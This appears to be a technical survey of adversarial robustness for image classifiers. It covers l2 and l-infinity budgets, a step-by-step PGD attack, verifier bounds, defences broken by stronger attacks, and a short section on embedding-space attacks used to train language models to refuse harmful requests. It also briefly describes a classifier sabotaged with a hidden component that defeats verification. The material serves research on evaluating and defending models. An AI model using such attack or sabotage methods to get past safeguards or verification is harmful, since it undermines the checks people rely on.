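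For example, let w = (3, 4), b = −3 and x = (0.5, 0.5). The score is 0.5 and ‖w‖ is 5, so the distance is 0.1. The nearest boundary point is (0.44, 0.42). By the same argument, the l-infinity distance uses the l1 norm of w, which is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, in place of ‖w‖. This distance is 0.5/7, or about 0.071, and the nearest point is about (0.429, 0.429).

The l2 distance from an input x to a linear classifier's decision boundary is its margin, |w·x + b|/‖w‖, so the classifier's prediction-change risk is P(|w·X + b| ≤ ε‖w‖). Estimating this risk takes one calculation per test input, with no search and no random points. A neural network's boundaries are curved, so for a network the formula is only a local approximation.

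### The steepest allowed step

The same geometry tells an attacker which way to push. Let g be the gradient of the network's loss at x, the list of rates at which the loss rises as each coordinate increases. For a small change δ, the loss rises by about g·δ. Under an l2 limit, the change that raises it most is

δ = ε g / ‖g‖,

the gradient rescaled to length ε. Under an l-infinity limit, the best choice is to move every coordinate by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign.

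For the gradient g = (3, 4), an l2 budget of 0.05 gives the step (0.03, 0.04), and an l-infinity budget of 0.04 gives (0.04, 0.04). The l2 step is proportional to the gradient, so the most influential coordinates change most. The l-infinity step changes both coordinates equally. As a result, l2 attacks tend to concentrate on the parts of the image that most affect the network's output, while l-infinity attacks spread a faint pattern over all of it.

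An attack that takes many such steps has to keep the total change within the budget ε. For l2, it scales any change longer than ε back to length ε. For l-infinity, it clips each coordinate of the change to between −ε and ε.

### Comparing budgets in 3,072 dimensions

The l2 and l-infinity norms satisfy

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d ‖δ‖∞,

and √3,072 is about 55.4. The earlier figure of 1.74 is 55.4 × 8/255, and it is the smallest radius at which an l2 ball contains the whole l-infinity ball of 8/255. A guarantee for l2 changes of up to 0.5 therefore covers l-infinity changes of up to only 2.3/255. In the other direction, a guarantee for l-infinity changes of up to 8/255 covers l2 changes of up to only 8/255, or 0.031.

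The comparison between the l2 and l-infinity budgets depends on how many coordinates the attacker changes. The table gives the largest change to each chosen coordinate, in grey levels, when the attacker changes them all by the same amount.

| Part of the CIFAR-10 image | Coordinates | l2 radius 0.5 | l-infinity radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour value of one pixel | 1 | 127.5 | 8 |
| One whole pixel | 3 | 73.6 | 8 |
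| A patch of 8 × 8 pixels | 192 | 9.2 | 8 |
| A patch of 16 × 16 pixels | 768 | 4.6 | 8 |
| The whole image | 3,072 | 2.3 | 8 |

The two budgets are equal at about 254 coordinates, or 85 pixels. The attacker can always make the change in the first row, because any value between 0 and 1 can move either up or down by 0.5 without leaving that range.

The same threshold appears for linear classifiers. An l2 attacker can shift the score by up to 0.5 times the l2 norm of w, and an l-infinity attacker by up to 8/255 times the l1 norm. If the weights are equal in size on k coordinates and zero elsewhere, the l1 norm is √k times the l2 norm, so the l-infinity attacker is stronger whenever k exceeds about 254. If the weights are spread evenly over the whole image, the l-infinity attacker can shift the score three and a half times as far.

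Image classifiers use information from much of the picture, so it is plausible that 8/255 is usually the harder test. Bunzel's survey is consistent with this, although its two lists contain different models. On unaltered images, the robust l2 models are on average 7.7 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model, compared with 12.0 points for the l-infinity models. Against ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the gaps are 3.5 and 7.6 points.

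### Why a radius does not transfer

ImageNet classifiers commonly take colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, which have d = 150,528 coordinates. If a 32 × 32 image is enlarged to this size by copying each pixel into a 7 × 7 block, each coordinate of a change to the small image is repeated 49 times. The l2 norm of the change therefore grows by a factor of √49 = 7, while its l-infinity norm stays the same. An l2 radius of 0.5 on the small image corresponds to 3.5 on the large one, although the picture and the change look the same.

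Keeping the radius at 0.5 makes the test much weaker per coordinate, because the root-mean-square change, ε/√d, falls from 2.3 grey levels to 0.33. Ordinary image files store whole grey levels, so an attacker who has to save the result can't change every coordinate by a third of a level. The attacker can change at most 16,256 coordinates, about 11% of the image, by one level each.

The radius also depends on the scale of the pixel values. A radius of 0.5 for values from 0 to 1 becomes 127.5 for values from 0 to 255. Many programs also standardise images before the network processes them, by subtracting each colour channel's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 for every channel, a pixel radius of 0.5 becomes 2 after standardisation, and a radius of 0.5 applied to the standardised values corresponds to a pixel radius of only 0.125. If the standard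 deviations differ between channels, a ball in pixel values becomes a stretched ball in standardised values, so no single radius is equivalent.

Two papers can thus both report "l2, ε = 0.5" when the changes they allow differ in size by a factor of four. A reader needs to know the dimension and scale of the inputs to interpret an l2 radius.

### Where the usual radii come from

Most recent l2 results for CIFAR-10 use a radius of 0.5, the value set by RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests submitted models with AutoAttack. Bunzel's survey took its robust models from this leaderboard. According to its early homepage, RobustBench began with l2 and l-infinity because they were the most studied norms, so the choice followed convention. The oldest models on its l2 list date from 2019.

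Some papers use 128/255 instead, which is 0.502. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) uses it alongside 8/255 for l-infinity, as does *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, a conference paper by Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues that grew out of part of that work. Writing the radius this way expresses it in grey levels. It can mislead readers into thinking that 128/255 is sixteen times the budget of 8/255, but the first number limits the l2 norm of the whole change and the second limits the change to each pixel value.

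The difference between 0.5 and 128/255 hardly affects results. Rebuffi and colleagues report that one of their networks classifies 80.38% of test images correctly at 128/255. The copy of RobustBench's model list in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* gives 80.42% for the same network at 0.5, a difference of four images in 10,000. The two evaluations also used slightly different attacks.

Half the brightness range looks like a round number chosen for convenience. Other datasets have their own values:

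- For MNIST, whose digits have 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, used an l2 radius of 1.5. The root-mean-square change is then 13.7 grey levels, and the budget is enough to turn two black pixels white.
- For ImageNet, the 2019 Robustness library, a widely used collection of code and trained models, includes a network trained at a radius of 3.0. This is 2.0 grey levels per coordinate, close to the CIFAR-10 convention after allowing for the larger image.
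- Rossolini's ImageNet experiments use 1.0 and 2.0, or about 0.7 and 1.3 grey levels per coordinate.

Attacks within even these small radii can fool ordinary ImageNet models. In Rossolini's experiments, a 20-step gradient attack with a budget of 1.0 succeeded on 99.9% of images for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. The same attack succeeded on 86.6% of images for ViT-B, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Raising the budget to 2.0 increased ViT-B's figure to 91.4%.

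### The best current results on CIFAR-10

The table shows progress at an l2 radius of 0.5. The figures up to 2024 come from the model list copied by Ecosyste.ms, and the last row comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues. A WideResNet is a convolutional network with many channels per layer, and the two numbers after its name give its depth and width.

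| Year | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| n/a | WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| 2019 | ResNet-50 | 90.83% | 69.24% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16, extra training data | 94.74% | 80.53% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16, extra training data | 95.74% | 82.32% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16, generated training images | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 95.51% | 84.33% |
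| 2025 | ViT-L/2 vision transformer, generated training images | 97.00% | 86.06% |

The ordinary network in the first row has a misclassification risk of about 5% and misclassifies every test image under attack. Among the robust networks, accuracy under attack rose by 11 points between 2019 and 2020, and by less than six points in the five years after that.

Wu and colleagues trained their transformers with TRADES on a mixture of real images and 50 million images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Their smaller transformer, with 85 million parameters, reached 85.86%, ahead of the best WideResNet in the table, which has 267 million, so size alone doesn't explain the improvement over the WideResNets. They acknowledge that the training is too expensive for many groups to reproduce the results.

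The best transformer misclassifies 3.0% of unaltered images and 13.9% under attack, so by the identity of Zhang and colleagues its boundary error is at least 10.9%. Wu and colleagues trained the same design against l-infinity changes of 8/255. Their network misclassifies 4.24% of unaltered images and 25.03% under attack, so its boundary error is at least 20.8%, almost twice as large. This is better evidence than Bunzel's averages that the l-infinity budget is harder, because the two networks have the same design and nearly the same training recipe.

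The top of the ranking is uncertain because sources give different figures for the MeanSparse network, which adds an operation that suppresses small variations inside the network. Bunzel lists it at 87.28% under AutoAttack, higher than Wu's result, but the copied model list gives it 84.33%. The lower figure probably comes from an attack that allows for the added operation. This is the case on the l-infinity leaderboard, where RobustBench lists a MeanSparse network at 75.28% under AutoAttack but gives 73.10%, obtained with such an attack, as the best known figure.

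The l-infinity network's failure rate is therefore at least 26.9%, not the 24.7% that AutoAttack alone gives. Wu's 86.06% also comes from AutoAttack alone, so a stronger attack could lower it, though the transformer has no such added operation to hinder a standard attack. Bunzel found in July 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024, so the leaderboard may be missing newer results.

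### Robustness in one norm need not carry over to another

The ranking of two classifiers by robustness can reverse when the norm changes. Suppose one linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images uses a single coordinate, and an input is 0.1 from its boundary in both the l2 and l-infinity norms. The input is safe at an l-infinity radius of 8/255 but not at an l2 radius of 0.5. Suppose a second linear classifier weights all 3,072 coordinates equally, and the input is an l2 distance of 1 from its boundary. The l-infinity distance is then 1/√3072, or about 4.6/255, so the input is safe at an l2 radius of 0.5 but not at an l-infinity radius of 8/255.

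Risse and colleagues found such a reversal in trained networks. For that reason, *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, also evaluates ten models from the l-infinity leaderboard at five l2 radii between 0.1 and 2.0 and at several l1 radii. One of its central claims is that testing in several norms exposes worst-case failures that testing in one norm misses.

Training against several norms at once is the natural remedy, but in the experiments of Risse and colleagues, the network regularised for several norms did worse than plain adversarial training at the smallest l-infinity radius.

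Adversarially trained networks handle some natural disturbances better than ordinary networks, but not all. In an example that accompanies the RobustBench code, three networks trained for l-infinity robustness classify between 22% and 39% of images correctly in heavy simulated fog, while an ordinary network classifies 74% correctly. According to the same documentation, adversarial training helps on average across all the simulated disturbances. Averaged this way, the accuracy of one of Rebuffi's networks trained for l2 robustness is 88.2%, compared with 82.8% for its l-infinity counterpart and 73.5% for an ordinary network. The l2 network was also 3.5 points more accurate than its counterpart on unaltered images, which accounts for much of the difference between the two.

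### Distance is a poor guide to what people see

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) argues that closeness in Lp norms such as l2 is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

Simple examples support the claim that a small l2 distance isn't necessary for two images to look alike. If a 32 × 32 image is black on the left and white on the right, moving the edge by one pixel changes 32 pixels, or 96 coordinates, by the full range. The l2 distance is √96, or 9.8, which is almost twenty times the usual budget, but few people would notice the shift. Brightening every value by 10 grey levels has an l2 norm of 2.2, more than four times the budget, and leaves the subject of a photograph clear.

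A small l2 distance doesn't guarantee that two images look alike either, because a coherent mark and scattered noise can have the same l2 norm. Within a budget of 0.5, an attacker can change one pixel by 74 grey levels in each colour, which can leave a visible speck. A faint change spread over the whole image can use the same budget and may be invisible.

The usual reply to the first half of the objection, essentially the one Carlini and colleagues give, is that an l2 test is a minimum requirement. Failing it is strong evidence of a flaw, although passing it is only weak evidence of general robustness. RobustBench's maintainers also defend such norms by listing uses outside security, including transfer learning (reusing a trained network for a new task) and making models easier to interpret. They have since added leaderboards for fog, blur and other disturbances that fall outside any small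 ball.

This reply works only if every point in the ball should have the same label as the centre, which is false when the radius is large enough.

### When the true label changes inside the ball

Suppose two images with different true labels are a distance D apart. If the radius is D/2 or more, the balls around them both contain the midpoint. The classifier gives the midpoint one label, which differs from the true label of at least one of the images. So under the corrupted-instance definition, no classifier can be both correct and robust on both images. Choosing a radius therefore assumes that truth proximity holds for the data at that distance.

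Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, examined what happens when the assumption fails. They altered inputs so that people gave them a different label while the model kept its original prediction. This worked even on models with a mathematical proof of robustness, because the altered inputs stayed inside the region where the proof guarantees a constant prediction. The proof was still valid, but the prediction it guaranteed was wrong for the altered inputs. They also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples make models more vulnerable to these changes.

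In experiments by Diochnos and colleagues, FIND-S learned a checklist that fails in the same way. Of the three risks, only error-region risk counts such failures.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised the problem for photographs at the standard l-infinity radius of 8/255. They fitted formulas that predict robustness from model size and the amount and quality of training data, and their predictions level off at about 90% accuracy under attack. They then ran a small human study on attacked images that fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy also levels off near 90%. They attributed this to attacks producing images that no longer match their original labels.

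If that estimate is right, zero is not a sensible target for corrupted-instance risk at this radius, and some of the errors that Wu's l-infinity network makes on 25% of attacked images are not really mistakes. But the study was small, and people also mislabel some unaltered CIFAR-10 images, which are tiny and often ambiguous. The estimate doesn't carry over to an l2 radius of 0.5, which allows a different set of changes, so the best l2 result, 86%, may be close to a similar ceiling or well below it.

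A smaller radius makes label changes rarer, but it also makes the test easier. People can check directly whether the altered images keep their original labels, but the work grows with the number of images and models.

### l2 balls on the inner vectors of language models

Text has no small changes like those in images, since replacing a word is a jump from one item to another. But a language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into an embedding, a list of numbers, and researchers can place a ball around that. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) trained models to refuse harmful requests while an attack shifted the embeddings. They found that this also made the models more resistant to attacks that rewrite the text. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) adds embedding changes to prompts that an attack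 has already rewritten. Latent adversarial training changes the activations, the numbers that the model computes in its middle layers.

In embedding space, ε is a length in learned coordinates, so it has no fixed unit. Multiplying every embedding by ten and adjusting the next layer to compensate would not change the model's behavior, but the same attack would need a radius ten times as large. A useful radius is therefore set relative to the typical length of that model's embeddings. It also matters whether ε limits the change to each token or to the whole text. If it limits each token, a text of 100 tokens can change by up to 10ε in total l2 norm.

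Most points in an l2 ball in embedding space correspond to no text, so a user who can only type cannot reach them. The failure rate at a given ε in that space therefore does not measure the model's adversarial risk on text inputs. These balls are mainly useful for generating difficult training examples with little compute.

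## Estimating adversarial risk with attacks and bounding it with proofs

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the exact distance from each test input to the decision boundary, and so the exact prediction-change risk. Deep networks have no such formula, so researchers bound their risk from below with attacks that find errors and from above with proofs that none exist near a given input.

### Why the worst case is hard to compute

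An image counts as a failure if any point in the ball around it gets a wrong label. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers, so the ball contains a finite number of images and a computer could in principle try them all. But shifting each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image up one level, down one level or not at all gives 3^3072 images, or about 10^1465, all within an l2 distance of 0.22 of the original. This is well inside the usual budget of 0.5.

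Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we fix which units are "on", the network is linear and the distance formula applies. However, 1,000 units have up to 2^1000 on-off patterns, and a ball can contain points with a great many of them. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, so the running time of every known algorithm can grow extremely fast with network size in some cases.

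### Projected gradient descent under the l2 norm

An attack searches for a single bad point instead of doing the calculation. To guide the search, it needs a measure of how close the network is to a mistake. A network gives every label a score and outputs the label with the highest score. Uesato and colleagues use the true label's score minus the highest score among the other labels. This difference is negative when the network is wrong, so the attack tries to reduce it, which is the same as increasing a loss equal to its negative.

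Projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD, is the standard search. Under an l2 budget ε, it works as follows for an original image x₀:

1. Start at a random point x in the ball around x₀.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x. One forward and one backward pass through the network give all 3,072 entries.
3. Move a fixed distance α in the direction of the gradient, to u = x + αg/‖g‖.
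4. If u is more than ε away from x₀, pull it straight back to the sphere, to x₀ + ε(u − x₀)/‖u − x₀‖.
5. Set any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1, so that the result is still an image.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the label is wrong or the steps run out.

Step 3 divides by ‖g‖ because the length of the gradient varies widely between networks and images. After the division, α is a distance in pixel space.

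For example, take an image with two pixel values, x₀ = (0.90, 0.50), a budget of ε = 0.25 and a step of α = 0.2. Suppose the random start is x = (0.96, 0.58) and the gradient there is (3, 4), which has length 5. The step adds 0.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.12, 0.16) and gives u = (1.08, 0.74). The change from x₀ is now (0.18, 0.24), which has length 0.30, so the projection multiplies the change by 0.25/0.30 to get (0.15, 0.20), and the point becomes (1.05, 0.70). The first value is brighter than white, so step 5 reduces it to 1.00.

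The final change is (0.10, 0.20), with a length of 0.224. Clipping can't push a point out of the ball, because x₀ is a valid image and clipping only moves values closer to it. It can leave part of the budget unused, as it does here, and later steps can use the rest to change the second pixel value further.

The loss of a deep network has many local peaks, and each run of an attack climbs towards only one of them. Researchers therefore repeat the search from several random starts and count the attack as successful if any run succeeds. Carlini and colleagues report that using at least 10 starting points has worked well.

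### Attacks give a lower bound

A successful attack proves that the ball around an image contains a point the model mislabels, but a failed attack doesn't prove that there is no such point, because a better search might have found one. The risk under attack on a test set is therefore at most the corrupted-instance risk on that set. As Uesato and colleagues point out, it is a biased estimate, unlike the ordinary test error. Using more test images doesn't remove the bias.

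Combining the results of several attacks image by image narrows the gap. Suppose one attack fools the model on images 1 to 5 in a set of ten, and another fools it on images 4 to 8. Each has a success rate of 50%, but together they show that the risk on this set is at least 80%. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting this per-image worst case instead of the best single attack's result.

### Proofs give an upper bound

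A formal verifier tries to prove that the true label keeps its lead at every point in the ball. It computes a lower bound on that lead, and if the bound is positive, no attack within the budget can make the model misclassify the image.

A proven bound can be too pessimistic. Suppose that an input x varies between −0.6 and 0.6, one unit computes a = x + 1, another computes b = x, and the true label's lead is a − b. The lead is always 1. Interval bound propagation, which *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes as the incomplete verifier that needs the least computation, computes a range for each unit separately. It gives 0.4 to 1.6 for a and −0.6 to 0.6 for b, so the lead could be as low as −0.2. The proof fails because the method doesn't account for a and b rising and falling together.

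Other verifiers keep track of such links. Alpha-beta-CROWN, for instance, bounds each non-linear function in the network with straight lines and carries these lines through the layers. If the result is inconclusive, it uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller cases, such as a unit being on or off, and bounds each one. A verifier that splits until every case has a proof or a counterexample is called complete, and with unlimited time it would give the exact answer. In practice it runs under a time limit, so some images remain undecided.

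Suppose a network mislabels 6 of 100 test images, attacks fool it on another 20, and a verifier proves 55 safe. The remaining 19 are undecided, so the corrupted-instance risk on these images is between 26% and 45%. Stronger attacks raise the lower bound, and tighter proofs reduce the upper one. Combining verifiers helps, as combining attacks does. Sidibomma and Samavi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, point out that a single loose verifier underestimates robustness because it rejects inputs that are robust.

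Both bounds apply only to the images tested. When the risk is near 25%, estimating it for the whole data source has a typical sampling error of about 4.3 percentage points with 100 images and 0.4 with 10,000.

The undecided group can be large even for small networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual contest, in which alpha-beta-CROWN came first among 13 tools. One of the contest's problem sets uses two vision transformers with only two or three layers, which label about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The l-infinity budget is 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. The designers removed every image that either a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts or a simple verifier could settle, then chose 100 of the remaining images for each network, so all the problems come from the gap between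 the two bounds. The transformers of Wu and colleagues, with 85 million or more parameters, are much harder to verify.

A proof can also fail because verifiers typically assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. Ladner and colleagues explain that judges in earlier contests allowed counterexamples a small numerical tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would be counted as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes a digit classifier with a hidden component that detects the precision of the computer's arithmetic. The classifier labels 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. The verifiers tested did not cover all such ways of running a network. The classifier was deliberately sabotaged, and ordinary networks are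 unlikely to behave so badly, but the example shows that a proof about a mathematical model of a program does not automatically apply to the program itself.

Proofs are also harder to get for the l2 norm. Much verification work uses l-infinity balls, which are boxes and so suit methods that track a range for each number. The smallest box around an l2 ball of radius 0.5 allows every pixel value to change by 0.5, enough to turn any image solid grey, so no useful proof could cover it. One alternative is a Lipschitz bound, a limit K on how much the lead can change per unit of l2 distance. If the lead is m, it can't reach zero within a distance of m/K. Another is randomized smoothing, which gives a certificate that holds with high probability.

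### Curves and distances

The distance from each test image to its nearest misclassified point determines the corrupted-instance risk at every radius. A minimum-distance attack estimates that distance directly. Instead of looking for the worst point within a fixed budget, it looks for the closest point that the network gets wrong. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write the resulting curve as

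ρ(ε) = share of test images with d(x) > ε,

where d(x) is the distance that the attack found. The estimated risk is 1 − ρ(ε). Since d(x) is never smaller than the true distance, this is a lower bound on the risk at every radius at once. An attack with a fixed budget needs a separate run for each radius.

Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, give an example of a difference in robustness that a test at a single radius can miss. They compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one trained on randomly altered images. The mean distance to an error was about 1.3 grey levels for the ordinary network and 2.6 for the other. But under a PGD attack at the usual l-infinity radius of 8/255, or 8 grey levels, the two networks' accuracies were nearly the same, 0% and 1.4%, because both networks usually fail at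 much smaller distances.

The method takes small PGD steps and stops as soon as the label changes, then runs a second attack and keeps the shorter distance for each image. The mean l2 distances were 0.146 for the ordinary network, 0.305 for the one trained on random alterations and 1.778 for an adversarially trained one.

They also used CLEVER to estimate a lower bound on the distance. CLEVER measures the gradient at random points around an image, extrapolates to the steepest slope nearby (in effect a Lipschitz bound), and divides the lead by that slope. The result is not guaranteed to be a lower bound, and it was often wrong. Under l2, with the largest sample size, between 14% and 17% of the scores were greater than the distance at which an attack had already succeeded, which is impossible for a true lower bound. For the network trained on random alterations, the figure under l-infinity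 was 54%. CLEVER was also the slowest evaluation in the study, taking 19 to 32 hours for 500 images.

### Defences that beat only the attack

A low risk under attack can mean that the network is robust or that the attack is poor. In 2018 this was a serious problem, because many published defences had been evaluated with attacks unsuited to them. Uesato and colleagues define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between its true adversarial risk and the risk measured with that attack. Training or designing a network to lower the measured risk can increase its obscurity without reducing its true risk.

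For example, a defence may compress the image before classifying it. Compression involves rounding, which has no useful gradient, so PGD has no direction to follow and can miss errors that are still there. Uesato and colleagues instead used SPSA, an attack that needs only the network's output. It draws a random list v of +1s and −1s, evaluates the loss at x + cv and x − cv for a small c, and uses the difference to estimate the slope along v. Averaging many such estimates gives an approximate gradient, and the attack then steps and projects as PGD does.

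The table shows the accuracy of several defences under l-infinity attacks, at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet.

| Defence | Data | Accuracy under the original type of attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning images with a generative model (PixelDefend) | CIFAR-10 | 75% | about 10% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | about 1% |
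| Cleaning images with a trained denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | 47% |

SPSA broke PixelDefend and JPEG compression. Gradient attacks, applied properly, broke the other two defences, the denoiser and random resizing. For the denoiser, running PGD on the denoiser and classifier together was enough. The original evaluation had attacked only the classifier and relied on the changes carrying over. For random resizing, the attack averaged over the random choices.

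Adversarial training was the exception, because SPSA was weaker than PGD against it. SPSA left the network with 51% accuracy and succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues took this as further evidence, though far from conclusive, that PGD is close to the best possible attack on networks with usable gradients. This is why the figures for adversarially trained networks deserve more trust than those for defences that interfere with the gradient.

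### Checks on an evaluation

Carlini and colleagues responded to such failures with a list of checks. Several of them rely on facts that must hold if an attack works properly:

- Doubling the number of steps should not increase the success rate. If it does, the search had not finished. At an l-infinity radius of 8/255, PGD with steps of one grey level usually converges in under 100 or 1,000 steps, while gradient-free attacks can need more than 100,000 queries.
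- A larger budget should never make the attack less successful, and a large enough one should make it succeed on every image. By the argument about grey images, no network can stay accurate on CIFAR-10 beyond an l2 radius of 0.5 × √3,072, or 27.7.
- Attacks that use gradients should beat attacks that don't. When they lose, the defence is probably masking its gradients.
- Changes built against a similar, undefended network should fool the defended one less often than direct attacks do.

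Random search is another check of this kind. For each image, the evaluator tries 10,000 or more random changes of the permitted size and confirms that they succeed less often than the attack. A more thorough version starts with random points far from the image and restricts the search to smaller distances each time a point causes an error. Carlini and colleagues suggest doing this for about a hundred images with a few hundred thousand samples each. If random search finds an error that the attack missed, the attack needs repair. If it finds nothing, the evaluator learns very little about the network, and Carlini and colleagues propose random search only as a test of the attack.

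None of these checks replaces an adaptive attack, which is designed for the specific defence by someone who knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass every item on the list.

### Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack turned much of this advice into a fixed procedure. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and diverse attacks. Two of its four attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the nearest boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and needs no gradient. A fixed suite can't adapt to a new defence, which is probably why AutoAttack overestimated the MeanSparse network's accuracy.

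Scionis and colleagues further object that AutoAttack gives a result for only one radius and doesn't indicate how much a stronger search would find. They built ensembles of minimum-distance attacks, chosen on 17 robust networks and tested on 13 others from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. To score an attack, they compared its whole curve with the best curve obtainable from all the attacks in their pool. Under l2, an ensemble limited to 4,000 passes through the network matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 networks, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 passes at a single radius. Under l-infinity, the largest ensemble, with 12,000 passes, matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13.

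The comparison somewhat favours the new ensembles because the benchmark curve comes from the same pool of attacks as the ensembles, and that pool doesn't include AutoAttack. The AutoAttack curves are also interpolated from about ten radii. Still, AutoAttack scored lower under l2 than under l-infinity on 26 of the 30 networks, which suggests that stronger attacks could usually raise published l2 risks by more than published l-infinity risks.

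Changing the l2 radius also moved 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 networks by at least five places in the ranking. A network trained against three norms and another trained only against l-infinity changes swapped places once the radius exceeded the usual 0.5.

Scionis and colleagues rank networks by the area under the curve, divided by the area for a hypothetical network that matches the largest distance of any model on each image. This removes the need to choose a radius, but the area under the curve is the mean distance, so the index ranks networks exactly as Siedel's mean distance would. It also counts robustness at large radii, where the true label may have changed.

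### How much certified robustness varies between training runs

Certified robustness is the share of test inputs for which a verifier completes a proof. It is fixed for a given trained network, apart from the effects of time limits and rounding. But researchers usually want to compare training methods, and a training run depends on a random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the data.

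Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST and another ten to detect frost in images of Mars. Within each group, the networks differed only in their seeds. They stopped training when accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST and 84% on the Mars images. They ran alpha-beta-CROWN on the same 100 test images for each network, with l-infinity budgets and a limit of five minutes per proof.

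| Data | Radius | Mean share proven | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The standard deviation of ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 on the Mars images, so networks with nearly identical error rates can have very different certified robustness.

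The standard deviation of 28.9 points on MNIST depends partly on the choice of radius. The mean share proven drops by 59 points between radii of 0.006 and 0.008, or about 30 points for every 0.001. The standard deviation therefore corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.001, or a quarter of a grey level, in the radius the networks can withstand. Plotted against ε, this would be a small sideways shift of the curve.

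Le and Cao compare the variation between seeds with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, which range from 2.04 to 9.85 points and come without confidence intervals. They conclude that this variation is larger than most of the gains. The MNIST results strongly support this conclusion, but the Mars results support it only at the radius with the largest variation. At the other five radii, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, which is less than several of the gains. The comparison may also be unfair, because Le and Cao used ordinary training, whereas work on certified robustness often trains networks to make proofs easier, and such networks may vary less. Le and Cao report only the proven share, so the variation could come from the networks' actual robustness or from how easy they are to verify.

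Choosing the best seed is not a reliable fix. When Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves, the networks' results on the two halves had a correlation of at least 0.966 on MNIST, but as low as 0.311 on the Mars images. A network that did well on one half of the Mars images often did little better than the others on the other half. It is safer to train several networks with each method and report the spread, though this multiplies the already large amount of computation the evaluation needs.

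## Estimating prediction change from random points on a sphere

Attacks can miss errors, and proofs are infeasible for most large networks. Drawing random points at distance ε from each test input and counting how often the prediction changes is much simpler. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* introduced this count in 2020 as prediction-change stress. Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, kept the formula but renamed it decision-function roughness, though some of the article's plots still have the old label. The formula requires only the classifier's predictions, not labels or gradients.

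### The procedure

For each test input, draw n vectors of standard Gaussian random numbers, one number per coordinate. Scale each vector to length ε, add it to the input and classify the result. Each new prediction that differs from the prediction on the original input counts as a flip. The share of flips among the n points estimates the input's flip fraction p(x), which is the share of the sphere's surface on which the prediction differs from the one at the centre. The average over all s test inputs is the sphere estimate:

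S(ε) = (1/s) Σᵢ (1/n) Σⱼ 1[f(yᵢⱼ) ≠ f(xᵢ)].

Here yᵢⱼ is the j-th random point around input xᵢ, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In pseudocode:

```
total = 0
any = 0
for i = 1 to s:
    flips = 0
    for j = 1 to n:
        z = d independent draws from the standard normal
        y = x[i] + epsilon * z / length(z)
        if f(y) != f(x[i]):
            flips = flips + 1
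    total = total + flips / n
    if flips > 0:
        any = any + 1
return total / s, any / s
```

The first number returned is the sphere estimate. The second is the share of inputs with at least one prediction change. It requires no extra model evaluations, and neither paper defines it as a measure.

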